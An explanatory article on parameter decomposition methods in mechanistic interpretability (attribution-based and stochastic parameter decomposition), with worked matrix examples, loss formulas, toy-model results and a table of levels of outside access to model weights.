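# Parameter decomposition of neural networks and its need for full access to the weights

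## Weights, activations and access to a model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights (or parameters), which an automatic training procedure sets. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that split a trained network's weights into many small parts that add up to the originals. The methods look for parts such that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to find out how a network arrives at its outputs. Most work in that field has instead studied activations, the temporary numbers that a network produces while it handles a particular input. The difference matters in practice to people outside the company that built a model, because a developer can show them the model's answers, or even its activations, and still keep the weights private.

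### One small layer in numbers

Most of a network's weights sit in rectangular tables, the weight matrices. Take a layer with two inputs, two outputs and this matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The layer multiplies its input by the matrix, and each row produces one output. For the input $x = (1, -1)$, the first row gives $3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot (-1) = 2$ and the second gives $1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot (-1) = -2$. The network then applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so turns $(2, -2)$ into $(2, 0)$. Suppose the network then adds these two numbers and outputs 2. This run from input to output is a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers are activations. A different input would change the activations but not the four weights.

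Training also needs a run in the other direction. Say the right answer was 1, and measure the error as the squared difference, $(2-1)^2 = 1$. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number of interest, giving how fast the error changes when that number changes slightly. The backward pass computes these slopes from the output back towards the input. At an output of 2 the error rises twice as fast as the output does. The first unit passes this slope of 2 back, and the second passes back nothing, because ReLU had set it to zero. Multiplying the slopes $(2, 0)$ by the inputs $(1, -1)$ gives the gradient for the weights:

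$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Training moves every weight a small step against its slope. With a step of 0.1, the top row becomes $(2.8, 1.2)$, the output falls to 1.6 and the error falls to 0.36. The same backward pass also gives gradients for the activations. For the two inputs, these are $(6, 2)$, the output's slope of 2 multiplied by the original top row $(3, 1)$. The gradients for an earlier layer would be computed from these values.

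A language model does this on a much larger scale. It takes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lays out their arithmetic. Each layer of a standard transformer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Attention uses four kinds of weight matrix (query, key, value and output) and splits its work among several heads that run in parallel. The MLP uses two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. Both modules add their results to the residual stream, a running vector at each position that later layers read from.

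All the weights can be written in a row instead of in tables, which is sometimes convenient. The small layer then becomes $(3, 1, 1, 3)$, a point in a four-dimensional space. A network's parameter space has one dimension for every weight. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) treats whole networks as points in this space.

### Many ways to split one matrix

A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of nonzero matrix, is the outer product of a write vector $U$ and a read vector $V$, so each of its entries is an entry of $U$ times an entry of $V$. Applied to an input, it takes the dot product of $V$ with the input and multiplies $U$ by the result. The weight gradient above is an example, with $U = (2, 0)$ and $V = (1, -1)$.

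Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them that suffices. The matrix $W$ has rank two. Here are three ways to write it:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

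There are infinitely many ways to write $W$ as such a sum. If the write vectors are the columns of a matrix $U$ and the read vectors are the columns of a matrix $V$, then $W = UV^\top$. For any invertible matrix $M$, the product $(UM)(M^{-1}V^\top)$ also equals $W$, but its pieces are generally different.

The sums are all exact, but they describe the layer's computation differently. In the second sum, the first piece depends on the input's overlap with $(1, 1)$. For the input $(1, -1)$ that overlap is $1 - 1 = 0$, so the piece contributes nothing and could be removed. For the input $(1, 1)$, the other piece could be removed. The split by columns needs both of its pieces for both inputs. But if the layer only ever received $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the split by columns would need one piece at a time and the second sum would need two. Which description is better therefore depends on the inputs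 the layer receives, and can't be determined from the four numbers in $W$ alone. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) make the same point about trained models in *Weights Read and Write Features*: a weight matrix generally has many decompositions, and the weights alone do not specify which pieces the model uses.

The standard way to choose the pieces is singular value decomposition, which picks pieces at right angles to each other and no more of them than the rank. For $W$ it gives the second sum. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compare their method to singular value decomposition, with two differences. Their method allows more pieces than the rank, and it looks for pieces that have similar effects on the rest of the network, including its nonlinear functions.

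### Superposition

A matrix may need to be split into more pieces than its rank because of superposition, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is some property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a small case with three features and only two numbers to store them in. Each feature has a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. If one feature is present with strength $t$, reading along the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$, and ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the feature is recovered exactly. If all three are present equally, the directions cancel and the result is the same as if no feature were present, so the method works only when features are rare enough that they seldom coincide. The matrix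 that stores the features has rank two, but its natural description has three pieces, one per feature, which a method limited to two pieces could not find. Superposition can also refer to computation, where a network computes more functions than it has neurons.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues showed that small trained ReLU networks can store features in superposition, arranged in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. They warned that it was very unclear how far this result applies to real networks, and the question remains partly unresolved. Researchers often cite polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as evidence of superposition, but Barez and colleagues note that these neurons can arise without it, and they class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

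### Methods that work on activations

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known attempt to pull superposed features apart. Someone runs the model over a large body of text and records the activations at one place, for instance the residual stream after a certain layer. The autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild each recorded vector $h$ from a long list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero. Its training minimises

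$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt vector, the first term is the rebuilding error, and the second is a charge on the size of the coefficients that pushes most of them to zero. Each coefficient, or latent, comes with a direction in activation space, and researchers then try to work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that switch it on. A transcoder has much the same form and a different target. Its training data are pairs of activations, what goes into an MLP and what comes out, and it learns to predict the second from the first through a sparse list of latents. Cross-layer transcoders extend this by letting latents read at one layer help to predict the MLP outputs of later layers too.

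In both cases the model's weights matter only because they produced the recordings. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* likens this to studying a program through its runtime variables without opening the source code. Goodfire is promoting parameter decomposition as the alternative, and activation-based methods have been applied at much larger scale. Shi and colleagues list an autoencoder with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million, about 12 million of them in use, for Claude 3 Sonnet. Transcoders do provide some information about computation, but they replace the MLP with a substitute that has a different mathematical form. Bushnaq and colleagues object that such a substitute is hard to relate back to the weights that perform the computation.

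### Comparing two models' predictions

Researchers usually use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much removing part of a language model changes its predictions. For each possible next token, they divide the original model's probability by the altered model's and take the logarithm. They then average these logarithms, weighting each token by its probability in the original model. KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token, and it has no upper limit.

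Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the original model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. An altered model that gives them 50% each has a KL divergence of about 0.37 from the original, while one that gives them 1% and 99% has a KL divergence of about 3.8. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) names KL divergence as the suitable comparison for language models and mean squared error as another option, which suits networks that output plain numbers.

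### Levels of access

The developer of a closed model decides which of these numbers an outsider may see or change. The small layer can illustrate six different levels of access.

| Level | What the outsider can do | In the small layer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Send an input and receive the answer, as text or as token probabilities | Send (1, −1), receive 2 |
| Reading activations | Also receive the internal numbers for that input | See (2, −2) and (2, 0) |
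| Editing activations | Overwrite internal numbers during a forward pass and receive the changed output | Replace (2, 0) with (0, 0), receive 0 |
| Gradients | Request a backward pass from a chosen output or error, for activations or for weights | Receive (6, 2), or the gradient matrix |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Submit training examples, let the developer continue the training on its own machines, and query the changed model | Submit "(1, −1) should give 1", then receive 1.6 where the answer used to be 2 |
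| The weights themselves | Hold a copy of every matrix, and run, inspect or alter it at will | Hold 3, 1, 1, 3 |

The first level is often called black-box access. Fitting an ordinary sparse autoencoder or transcoder requires the second level, since it trains only on recorded activations. Checking whether the rebuilt activations can replace the original ones requires the third. Some autoencoders are trained directly on the KL divergence that this replacement causes at the model's output, which also requires gradients.

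The levels in the table are not strictly cumulative. For example, a developer can offer hosted fine-tuning without revealing any activations. A gradient for the weights contains far more numbers than a gradient for activations, because it has one entry per weight. Limited access can also reveal some of the weights. The gradient $(6, 2)$ is twice the top row of $W$, so an outsider who receives it and knows that the slope is 2 can work out half of the matrix. Only the last level includes all the others, given enough hardware to run the model. Arrangements that let outsiders run specified operations on a model without giving them a copy of the weights are called structured access.

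### From Apollo Research to Goodfire

A small group of researchers developed most of the methods. Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the first in January 2025. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which tests components by removing random amounts of them, followed in June 2025. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who wrote the SPD paper, had all worked on APD and were by then at Goodfire, an interpretability company. According to a footnote in the paper, Bushnaq and Braun did the work mainly while still at Apollo. In episode 41 of the podcast AXRP, also from June 2025, Filan (2025) introduced Sharkey as a Goodfire researcher who had recently left Apollo, which he had co-founded.

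The paper on adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, because APD was already taken) is dated April 2026, and Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives 5 May as the release date. VPD searches for the most damaging removals instead of drawing them at random. The group used it to decompose a whole language model for the first time, a small one with 67 million weights. In July 2026, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduced targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), which restricts the search to the weights that a chosen set of inputs uses. Antoine Vigouroux did that work at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. In September, Cao and colleagues at the University of Florida tied weight components to activation features and tested the result on models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights, using one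 matrix from each model.

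## Parameter components and attribution-based decomposition

APD treats a network's weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. Researchers propose that each component is one mechanism of the network, meaning one step in its algorithm. Apollo Research gave the example of a language model that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that look up this fact would make up one component, even if they are scattered across many neurons and several layers. The component's other entries would be zero.

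Researchers can test this example by subtracting the component from the weights. This should change the answer to a prompt that calls for the fact but make no difference on a prompt about chess. Researchers call such a removal an ablation. A partial ablation scales the component down instead of removing it.

### The case for parameter space

Training changes only a network's weights, so whatever the network has learned must be there. Braun and colleagues conclude that the natural place to look for mechanisms is parameter space, where a network's full set of weights is a single vector. Christensen and Smith (2025) similarly argue in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* that if gradient descent writes mechanisms directly into the weights, researchers should look for them there. This reasoning supports searching the weights, but it doesn't establish that each mechanism is a separate vector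 or that these vectors add up to the network's full weight vector.

Parameter space can at least represent the kinds of mechanism that researchers expect to find. The full weight vector does everything the network does and the zero vector does nothing, so a vector between them could plausibly implement part of the algorithm. Computations seem to span multiple neurons, attention heads and even layers, and a single vector in parameter space can have entries in all of these. It can also represent a computation with more than one dimension. In Filan's interview, Sharkey mentioned the days of the week, which some language models place around a circle. A single two-dimensional object describes them more briefly than seven separate directions would, and it keeps the days in order.

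The idea that mechanisms simply add is a substantive assumption, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. Write $\theta^*$ for the network's weights and $P_1, \dots, P_C$ for the components. The assumption has two parts. The components sum to the weights,

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

and on any one input it is possible to ablate the inactive components, fully or partially and in any combination, with almost no effect on the output.

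The words "in any combination" rule out a kind of decomposition that explains nothing. In such a decomposition, the first hundred components could be specialist networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks but otherwise unrelated to it, and the last could be the original weights minus the sum of the specialists' weights. These components would add up exactly to the original weights, and one would always be enough for the task at hand, but they would reveal nothing about how the original network works. The decomposition is excluded because keeping the right specialist and adding back a random half of the other components would produce weights that no longer do the task.

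Braun and colleagues found that parameter linearity held approximately in their toy models, and existing theoretical constructions of computation in superposition also satisfy it. They consider it an empirical question whether it holds in realistic networks. Other methods start from the same premise, such as the local loss landscape decomposition that Christensen and Smith describe. It also looks for sparsely used directions in parameter space, but fits them to gradients for individual inputs instead of to the weights.

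### Three requirements and their source

A sum that comes out right still leaves infinitely many choices, as the different splits of the small matrix $W$ showed. APD narrows them down with three requirements:

- Parameter faithfulness: the components sum to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component uses as little computational machinery as possible, which in practice means few layers and low-rank matrices.

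Without the last requirement, the whole network could count as a single component, because it would sum to the weights and only one component would ever be active. In the 2026 VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues list four requirements because they state separately that the output must be preserved under every combination of ablations.

Minimality and simplicity come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. APD is meant to shorten the description of the mechanisms a network uses on one input, averaged over the training data. If every component is a rank-one matrix, the description must include the index of each active component, which takes $\log_2 C$ bits for $C$ components, and the size of its effect, which takes a fixed number of bits $\alpha$. With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 8$, each active component takes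 18 bits.

Now take two rank-one components that are always active together. Listed separately they cost 36 bits. Merged into one rank-two component they need only one name, and the cost falls to 26. If the two often occurred apart, merging would waste bits, since the description would have to record both sizes every time. With these numbers, and two components that are active equally often, merging pays once each is active on more than about 62% of the inputs that use the other. The general formula is

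$$L_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c \text{ active on } x} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_{l} \text{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big)$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ that lies in weight matrix $l$. The first term counts active components, which is minimality, and the second adds up their ranks, which is simplicity. The number $\alpha$ works like the resolution of a microscope. At zero, everything merges back into the original network, and as it grows without limit every component becomes rank-one.

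The formula does not tie the components to this particular network, so Braun and colleagues add parameter faithfulness as a separate term. They argue that it also prevents feature splitting, in which larger autoencoders or transcoders find narrower features. If a layer applies only one linear map, a transcoder can keep improving its score by adding latents that respond to fewer and fewer inputs. Parameter components must sum to the network's weights, so adding more of them brings no such gain.

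The principle does not determine how much error in the output to accept, and Sharkey told Filan that he expected a trade-off curve instead of a single best answer. The result also depends on the inputs. Filan asked whether APD might group a car's steering wheel and speedometer together, since both operate whenever the car is moving. Sharkey agreed that separating mechanisms requires inputs that use one without the other. He also accepted that some networks, perhaps including small ones trained only on modular addition, might use all their mechanisms on every input, in which case APD would return the original network as a single component.

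### One training step

APD starts with randomly initialised components and trains them while the network's own weights stay fixed. Each step takes a batch of inputs $x$ and does four things:

1. Run the original network forward to get its output $f(x, \theta^*)$.
2. Run backward from each output to get its gradient for every weight, and use these gradients to estimate how much each component matters. The estimate is the component's attribution.
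3. Keep the $k$ components with the largest attributions, and add them up to make a new weight vector $\kappa(x)$.
4. Run forward again with $\kappa(x)$ in place of the original weights, then run backward to adjust the components so that the two outputs agree better.

Step 2 needs an approximation because testing every combination of ablations would take far too many forward passes. For a network with $d$ outputs, the attribution of component $c$ is

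$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d} \sum_{o=1}^{d} \Big( \sum_{i} \frac{\partial f_o(x, \theta^*)}{\partial \theta_i} \, P_{c,i} \Big)^2}$$

The inner sum multiplies each entry of the component by the derivative of output $o$ with respect to that weight and adds the products. If the network were linear in its weights, this sum would equal the change in output $o$ from removing the component.

For the input $(1, -1)$, the small layer's output was 2, and the gradient of that output is $(1, -1)$ in the top row and zero in the bottom row. If $W$ is split into a matrix filled with 2s and a matrix with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, the attribution of the matrix of 2s is $2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot (-1) = 0$, and that of the other is $1 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot (-1) = 2$. With $k = 1$, APD keeps only the second matrix, and the second forward pass gives 2 again. If the components were instead the two columns of $W$,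 their attributions would be 3 and 1. APD would keep the first column, and the output would be 4 instead of 2, an error for training to correct.

The full loss adds up three terms:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i} \Big( \theta^*_i - \sum_{c} P_{c,i} \Big)^2 + \beta \, D\big( f(x, \theta^*), f(x, \kappa(x)) \big) + \alpha \sum_{c \text{ kept}} \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first is the faithfulness loss, the squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components. The second is the minimality loss, where $D$ is the mean squared error or KL divergence between the two outputs. In some experiments Braun and colleagues also matched some of the hidden activations, because a component might otherwise learn to produce the right answer by a different computation.

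The last term is the simplicity loss. A matrix's rank is the number of its nonzero singular values, which are the strengths $\lambda$ of the pieces that singular value decomposition produces. Rank only changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. APD instead penalizes the sum of the singular values, each raised to a power $p$ of at most 1. This sum is based on the Schatten norm. The small matrix $W$ has singular values 4 and 2. With $p = 0.9$, keeping all of $W$ as one component gives a simplicity loss of about 5.3 on every input. With the split that worked above, the loss on the input $(1, -1)$ is about 1.9. To avoid computing singular values at every step, APD stores each component's matrices as sums of outer products and uses the sizes of those products instead.

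Filan asked Sharkey why choosing a few components separately for each input should lead to components that many inputs share, since this isn't obvious. Sharkey answered that small differences between components grow. If two components both respond to the same feature, one will usually have a slightly larger attribution. That component is selected and trained, so it is more likely to be selected the next time the feature appears.

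### Recovering features from superposition

The usual difficulty with judging a decomposition is that nobody knows the right answer. Braun and colleagues therefore used toy networks whose mechanisms they could work out beforehand. The simplest was the toy model of superposition by Elhage and colleagues, which squeezes its input into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

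In the smaller version, $W$ has two rows and five columns, so five input features have to share two hidden dimensions. Each feature is present with a probability of 5%, at a random strength between 0 and 1. The columns of the trained matrix point to the corners of a pentagon. An idealised version, with every column of length one, is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

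If only the second feature is present, the multiplication $Wx$ uses only the second column. The other columns matter only when the model maps back to the five features, where they cause false readings that the bias $b$ and the ReLU mostly remove. Setting those four columns to zero would therefore hardly change the output. So the expected mechanisms are five matrices, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. They sum to $W$, each has rank one, and one is enough when one feature is present. Singular value decomposition would give only two pieces, as in the earlier case with three features.

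APD found all five. To measure the match, Braun and colleagues compared each column of $W$ with the corresponding column of the component closest to it in direction. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.998. The lengths were less accurate, at 89% of the originals on average. In the idealised network, a typical component would look roughly like this:

$$P_2 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.28 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.85 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

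Since the components summed to $W$, the missing tenth of each column must be in other components. Braun and colleagues call this shrinkage and suspect it comes from a conflict between the simplicity and minimality losses. The simplicity loss penalises large singular values. The network's output contains some interference between features, and components can reproduce this interference by including small amounts of each other's columns.

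A larger version with 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions gave a cosine similarity of 0.996 and lengths of 93.5%, and it was easier to train. According to Sharkey, the vectors have little room to move past each other in two dimensions, but in ten they can do so without interfering. To get a good result from the smaller network, Braun and colleagues had to compute attributions from the partly trained components instead of the original network, a change that did not help elsewhere.

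### More functions than neurons

Storing features is a limited test of a method meant to find computations, so Braun and colleagues next trained a toy network to compute $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs, using an MLP with only 50 neurons. Each input is nonzero 1% of the time, with a value between $-1$ and 1. A fixed random matrix writes the inputs into a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose reads the outputs back. The residual stream already carries $x_i$ forward, so the MLP only has to compute $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$.

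A network with one neuron per function would compute 50 of the functions perfectly and omit the other 50. The trained network did better overall by spreading each function across several neurons and using each neuron for several functions. It was still imprecise, and when one input was 1 and the rest were 0, the corresponding output was about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation because they could not establish whether it depended on rare inputs, as computation in superposition does.

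The APD paper decomposed only the two MLP matrices, which contain about 100,000 weights. It started with 130 components for the 100 functions, because some components stop being active on any input during training. APD learned a component for each function, and these components used largely the same neurons as the original network, though shrinkage appeared again. The SPD paper later disputed how APD had split the second matrix.

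To check that each component implemented a separate function, Braun and colleagues repeatedly removed half of the components at random. The error usually stayed low when they kept the components for the inputs that were present, and rose sharply when they removed those too. But in both cases the errors fell into two clusters, because some components also partly implemented a second function.

The choice of $k$ caused some of this mixing. On average one input is nonzero at a time, which suggests $k = 1$. But APD applies $k$ to a whole batch, so it can be a fraction, and the main experiment used 1.28. In a batch of 2,048 inputs, APD therefore kept the 2,621 largest attributions. This left spare components on most batches, and APD spread some functions across several of them. When APD could activate only one component per input, the error was large for a noticeable share of the functions. Retraining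 with $k = 1$ reduced that problem but produced more components that each computed two complete functions. Forcing every component to have rank one within each layer almost removed both faults, and the next method adopted this constraint permanently.

The last of the three main toy models split the same 50 neurons between two successive MLPs, so that a single function could use neurons in both. Starting from 200 candidates, APD found components that spanned both layers, although more components combined two functions than in the one-layer model. This is direct evidence that a vector in parameter space can capture a mechanism that crosses layers.

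The method worked less well on another two-layer network, which is described in the paper's appendix. Braun and colleagues set this network's weights by hand so that four groups of 10 neurons each approximated a different trigonometric function, with a separate on-off switch for each group. In the example they published, which they describe as cherry-picked, the components mostly corresponded to one function each. However, some components contained weights that were zero in the original network, and others lacked weights they should have had. Sharkey said that gradient attributions had not suited this network.

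Filan objected that these experiments mostly tested representations, since the right answer was nearly always one component per input feature. Sharkey shared the concern and proposed putting a rotation in the middle of the model of superposition. Every input would use the whole rotation, so APD should find it as one additional component. He could not remember whether the team had got this to work. Bushnaq and colleagues reported in the SPD paper that APD failed on a very similar network, which had an identity matrix in the middle instead of a rotation.

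### Weaknesses

Sharkey told Filan that the team chose $k$ by searching for values that gave the known answer. No such answer is known for a real language model. The settings that worked also varied a lot between toy models. In the table, the average number of active features follows from the probabilities that Braun and colleagues report, and the weights are the multipliers on each loss.

| Network | Average active features per input | $k$ | Weight on minimality | Weight on simplicity | Training steps |
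|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.7 | 20,000 |
| Superposition, 40 features | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Compressed computation, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 10 | 40,000 |
| Compressed computation, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 7 | 10,000 |
| Hand-coded functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 | 5 | 5 | 200,000 |

So even someone who knew how many features to expect could not have worked out the right $k$ from that number. Braun and colleagues thought the loss weights affected the outcome more than $k$ did, while the SPD paper singles out $k$ as the most sensitive setting. Sharkey found it hard to tell which mattered more, because so many settings had to be right at once. Braun and colleagues had less trouble with their larger toy models and hoped that part of the problem would disappear with scale.

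The attributions can also be badly wrong, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and removing a component is usually a large one. Attention, for example, uses a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one. With two token positions and scores of 10 and 0, the first position gets 99.995% of the attention. The softmax is almost flat at that point, so extrapolating from its gradient predicts that cutting the score from 10 to 0 would lower the share by about 0.05 percentage points. The share would actually fall to 50%. APD would therefore rate the component behind that score as unimportant.

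Such mistakes are hard to undo because the output comparison trains only the selected components. If APD wrongly leaves out a component, that input provides no training signal that the output needed it. The SPD paper adds that the cut-off makes training unstable, since a slight change in an attribution can switch a component fully on or off. Its explanation of shrinkage differs slightly from the original one. The simplicity loss makes correctly oriented components too small, so they no longer add up to the weights and other components have to make up the difference. On this account, simplicity conflicts with parameter faithfulness.

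APD also favours mechanisms that sit in one layer. The simplicity loss sums the ranks of the individual matrices, so the same computation can have a higher loss when a network spreads it across two layers. Braun and colleagues wanted a measure that would not depend on how a network arranges its layers, but they did not have one.

The most immediate obstacle to using APD on a language model was memory. Each component is a vector with one entry for every weight in the network, so a thousand components need roughly a thousand times as much memory as the network itself. Most of that memory is wasted if the typical mechanism has low rank and occupies only a few layers, as theories of computation in superposition suggest.

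## Causal importance and stochastic decomposition

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) has the same aim as APD, but Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the full-size components with subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix. They also replaced the gradient attributions and the fixed number $k$ of active components with a small auxiliary network, trained to predict how far each subcomponent can shrink on a given input before the output changes.

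### Rank-one subcomponents

SPD approximates each weight matrix $W^l$ by a sum of $C$ outer products:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U^l_c (V^l_c)^\top$$

Researchers choose $C$, which can be larger than the rank of the matrix to leave room for mechanisms in superposition. SPD's subcomponents take much less memory than APD's full-size components. The compressed-computation network has 50 neurons and a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, so each of its two MLP matrices contains 50,000 weights. A subcomponent needs only a write vector and a read vector, or 1,050 numbers. SPD began with 100 subcomponents per matrix, or 210,000 numbers in total, while APD's 130 components contain 13 million.

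A rank-one piece of one matrix is already about as simple as a component can be, so SPD has no separate simplicity loss.

### Causal importance and random masks

The causal importance $g$ of a subcomponent is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At 1, the network needs the whole subcomponent to produce its output. At 0, removing any amount of the subcomponent, alone or together with any other unimportant ones, doesn't change the output. At 0.95, one can remove up to 5% of the subcomponent without changing the output.

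SPD tests these values by removing random amounts. For each subcomponent it draws a number $r$ uniformly from 0 to 1, and multiplies the subcomponent by the ablation mask

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

which always lies between $g$ and 1:

| Causal importance $g$ | Random draw $r$ | Mask $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | any value | 1 |

Take the small layer again, whose matrix $W$ has the rows $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$, and split it into a matrix filled with 2s and a matrix with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. For the input $(1, -1)$ the layer's output is 2. Suppose the matrix of 2s has an importance of 0 and the other piece an importance of 1, and the draw for the matrix of 2s is 0.3. The masked weights are

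$$0.3 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

They turn $(1, -1)$ into $(2, -2)$, and after the ReLU the output is 2, as before. Any other draw would give the same result.

Suppose we instead split $W$ into its two columns, and give the first an importance of 1 and the second an importance of 0. With the same draw, the masked matrix has rows $(3, 0.3)$ and $(1, 0.9)$, and the output is 2.8. The output changes with every draw unless both columns have an importance of 1. The importances then add up to 2 on this input, compared with 1 for the other split. SPD penalises this total, so it favours the other split, although both add up exactly to $W$.

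SPD trains a causal-importance network to predict importance instead of measuring it directly. In the toy experiments, this network was a separate small MLP for each subcomponent, usually with 16 hidden neurons. Each MLP's only input is the dot product of the subcomponent's read vector with the activations that enter the matrix. In the example, the dot product is 0 for the matrix of 2s and 2 for the other piece, so the MLP only has to learn that 0 means unimportant. Gradients pass through the mask because it is a simple function of $g$. For example, at a draw of 0.3, raising $g$ by 0.1 raises the mask by 0.07. Training can therefore adjust the predictions and the subcomponents together.

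### The four losses

Write $W'^l$ for the masked version of matrix $l$, $N$ for the number of weights, $L$ for the number of matrices and $D$ for the difference between two outputs. The four losses are

$$L_{\text{faith}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l} \Big\| W^l - \sum_c U^l_c (V^l_c)^\top \Big\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{stoch}} = D\big( f(x \mid W'^1, \dots, W'^L),\; f(x \mid W) \big)$$

$$L_{\text{layer}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l} D\big( f(x \mid W^1, \dots, W'^l, \dots, W^L),\; f(x \mid W) \big)$$

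$$L_{\text{min}} = \sum_{l} \sum_{c} |g^l_c(x)|^p$$

and SPD minimises $L_{\text{faith}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{stoch}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{layer}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{min}}$.

The faithfulness loss is the same as APD's, averaged over the weights. Without it, the subcomponents would only have to reproduce the outputs, which a different set of weights might do just as well.

The stochastic reconstruction loss masks every matrix at once and compares the resulting output with the original. Without this loss, the layerwise loss would still test each matrix separately, but SPD would not test removals in several matrices together. If both losses were missing, nothing would counteract the minimality loss. Every importance could then fall to zero, and any split that adds up to the weights would satisfy the remaining losses.

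The layerwise loss masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others intact. In principle it's redundant, because randomly masking every matrix already covers the cases in which all the other masks equal 1. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because a forward pass with random masks everywhere gives a noisy training signal.

Without the minimality loss, the causal-importance network could predict 1 for every subcomponent on every input. All the masks would then equal 1, and the outputs would match perfectly, but the decomposition would not show which parts the network uses.

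The exponent $p$ can be larger than 1. In a sparse autoencoder, an exponent above 1 would favour splitting features, because replacing one coefficient of 1 with two of 0.5 lowers a squared penalty from 1 to 0.5. In SPD, both halves of a split subcomponent are still necessary, so each keeps an importance of about 1 and the penalty rises from 1 to 2.

These changes remove several of APD's weaknesses. A subcomponent with an importance of zero still gets a random mask that is almost never exactly zero, so gradients reach it and can correct a wrong prediction of its importance. APD's top-$k$ rule prevented this. Shrinkage also mostly disappears, because SPD penalises importances rather than the sizes of the weights. The researcher still has to choose $\beta_3$, the weight on minimality, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that the results were much less sensitive to it than to $k$.

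### Results on toy networks

SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in all the main APD toy models and in two harder networks. For the superposition models, the table compares each column of the original matrix with its best-matching subcomponent, by cosine similarity and relative length. The APD figures come from the paper by Braun and colleagues, the predecessor to Bushnaq and colleagues' paper.

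| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features in 2 dimensions | Similarity 0.998, length 89% | Similarity 1.000, length 99.3% |
| Superposition, 40 features in 10 dimensions | Similarity 0.996, length 93.5% | Similarity 1.000, length 101.0% |
| 5 features, with an added identity matrix | Failed | Similarity 1.000, length 99.2% |
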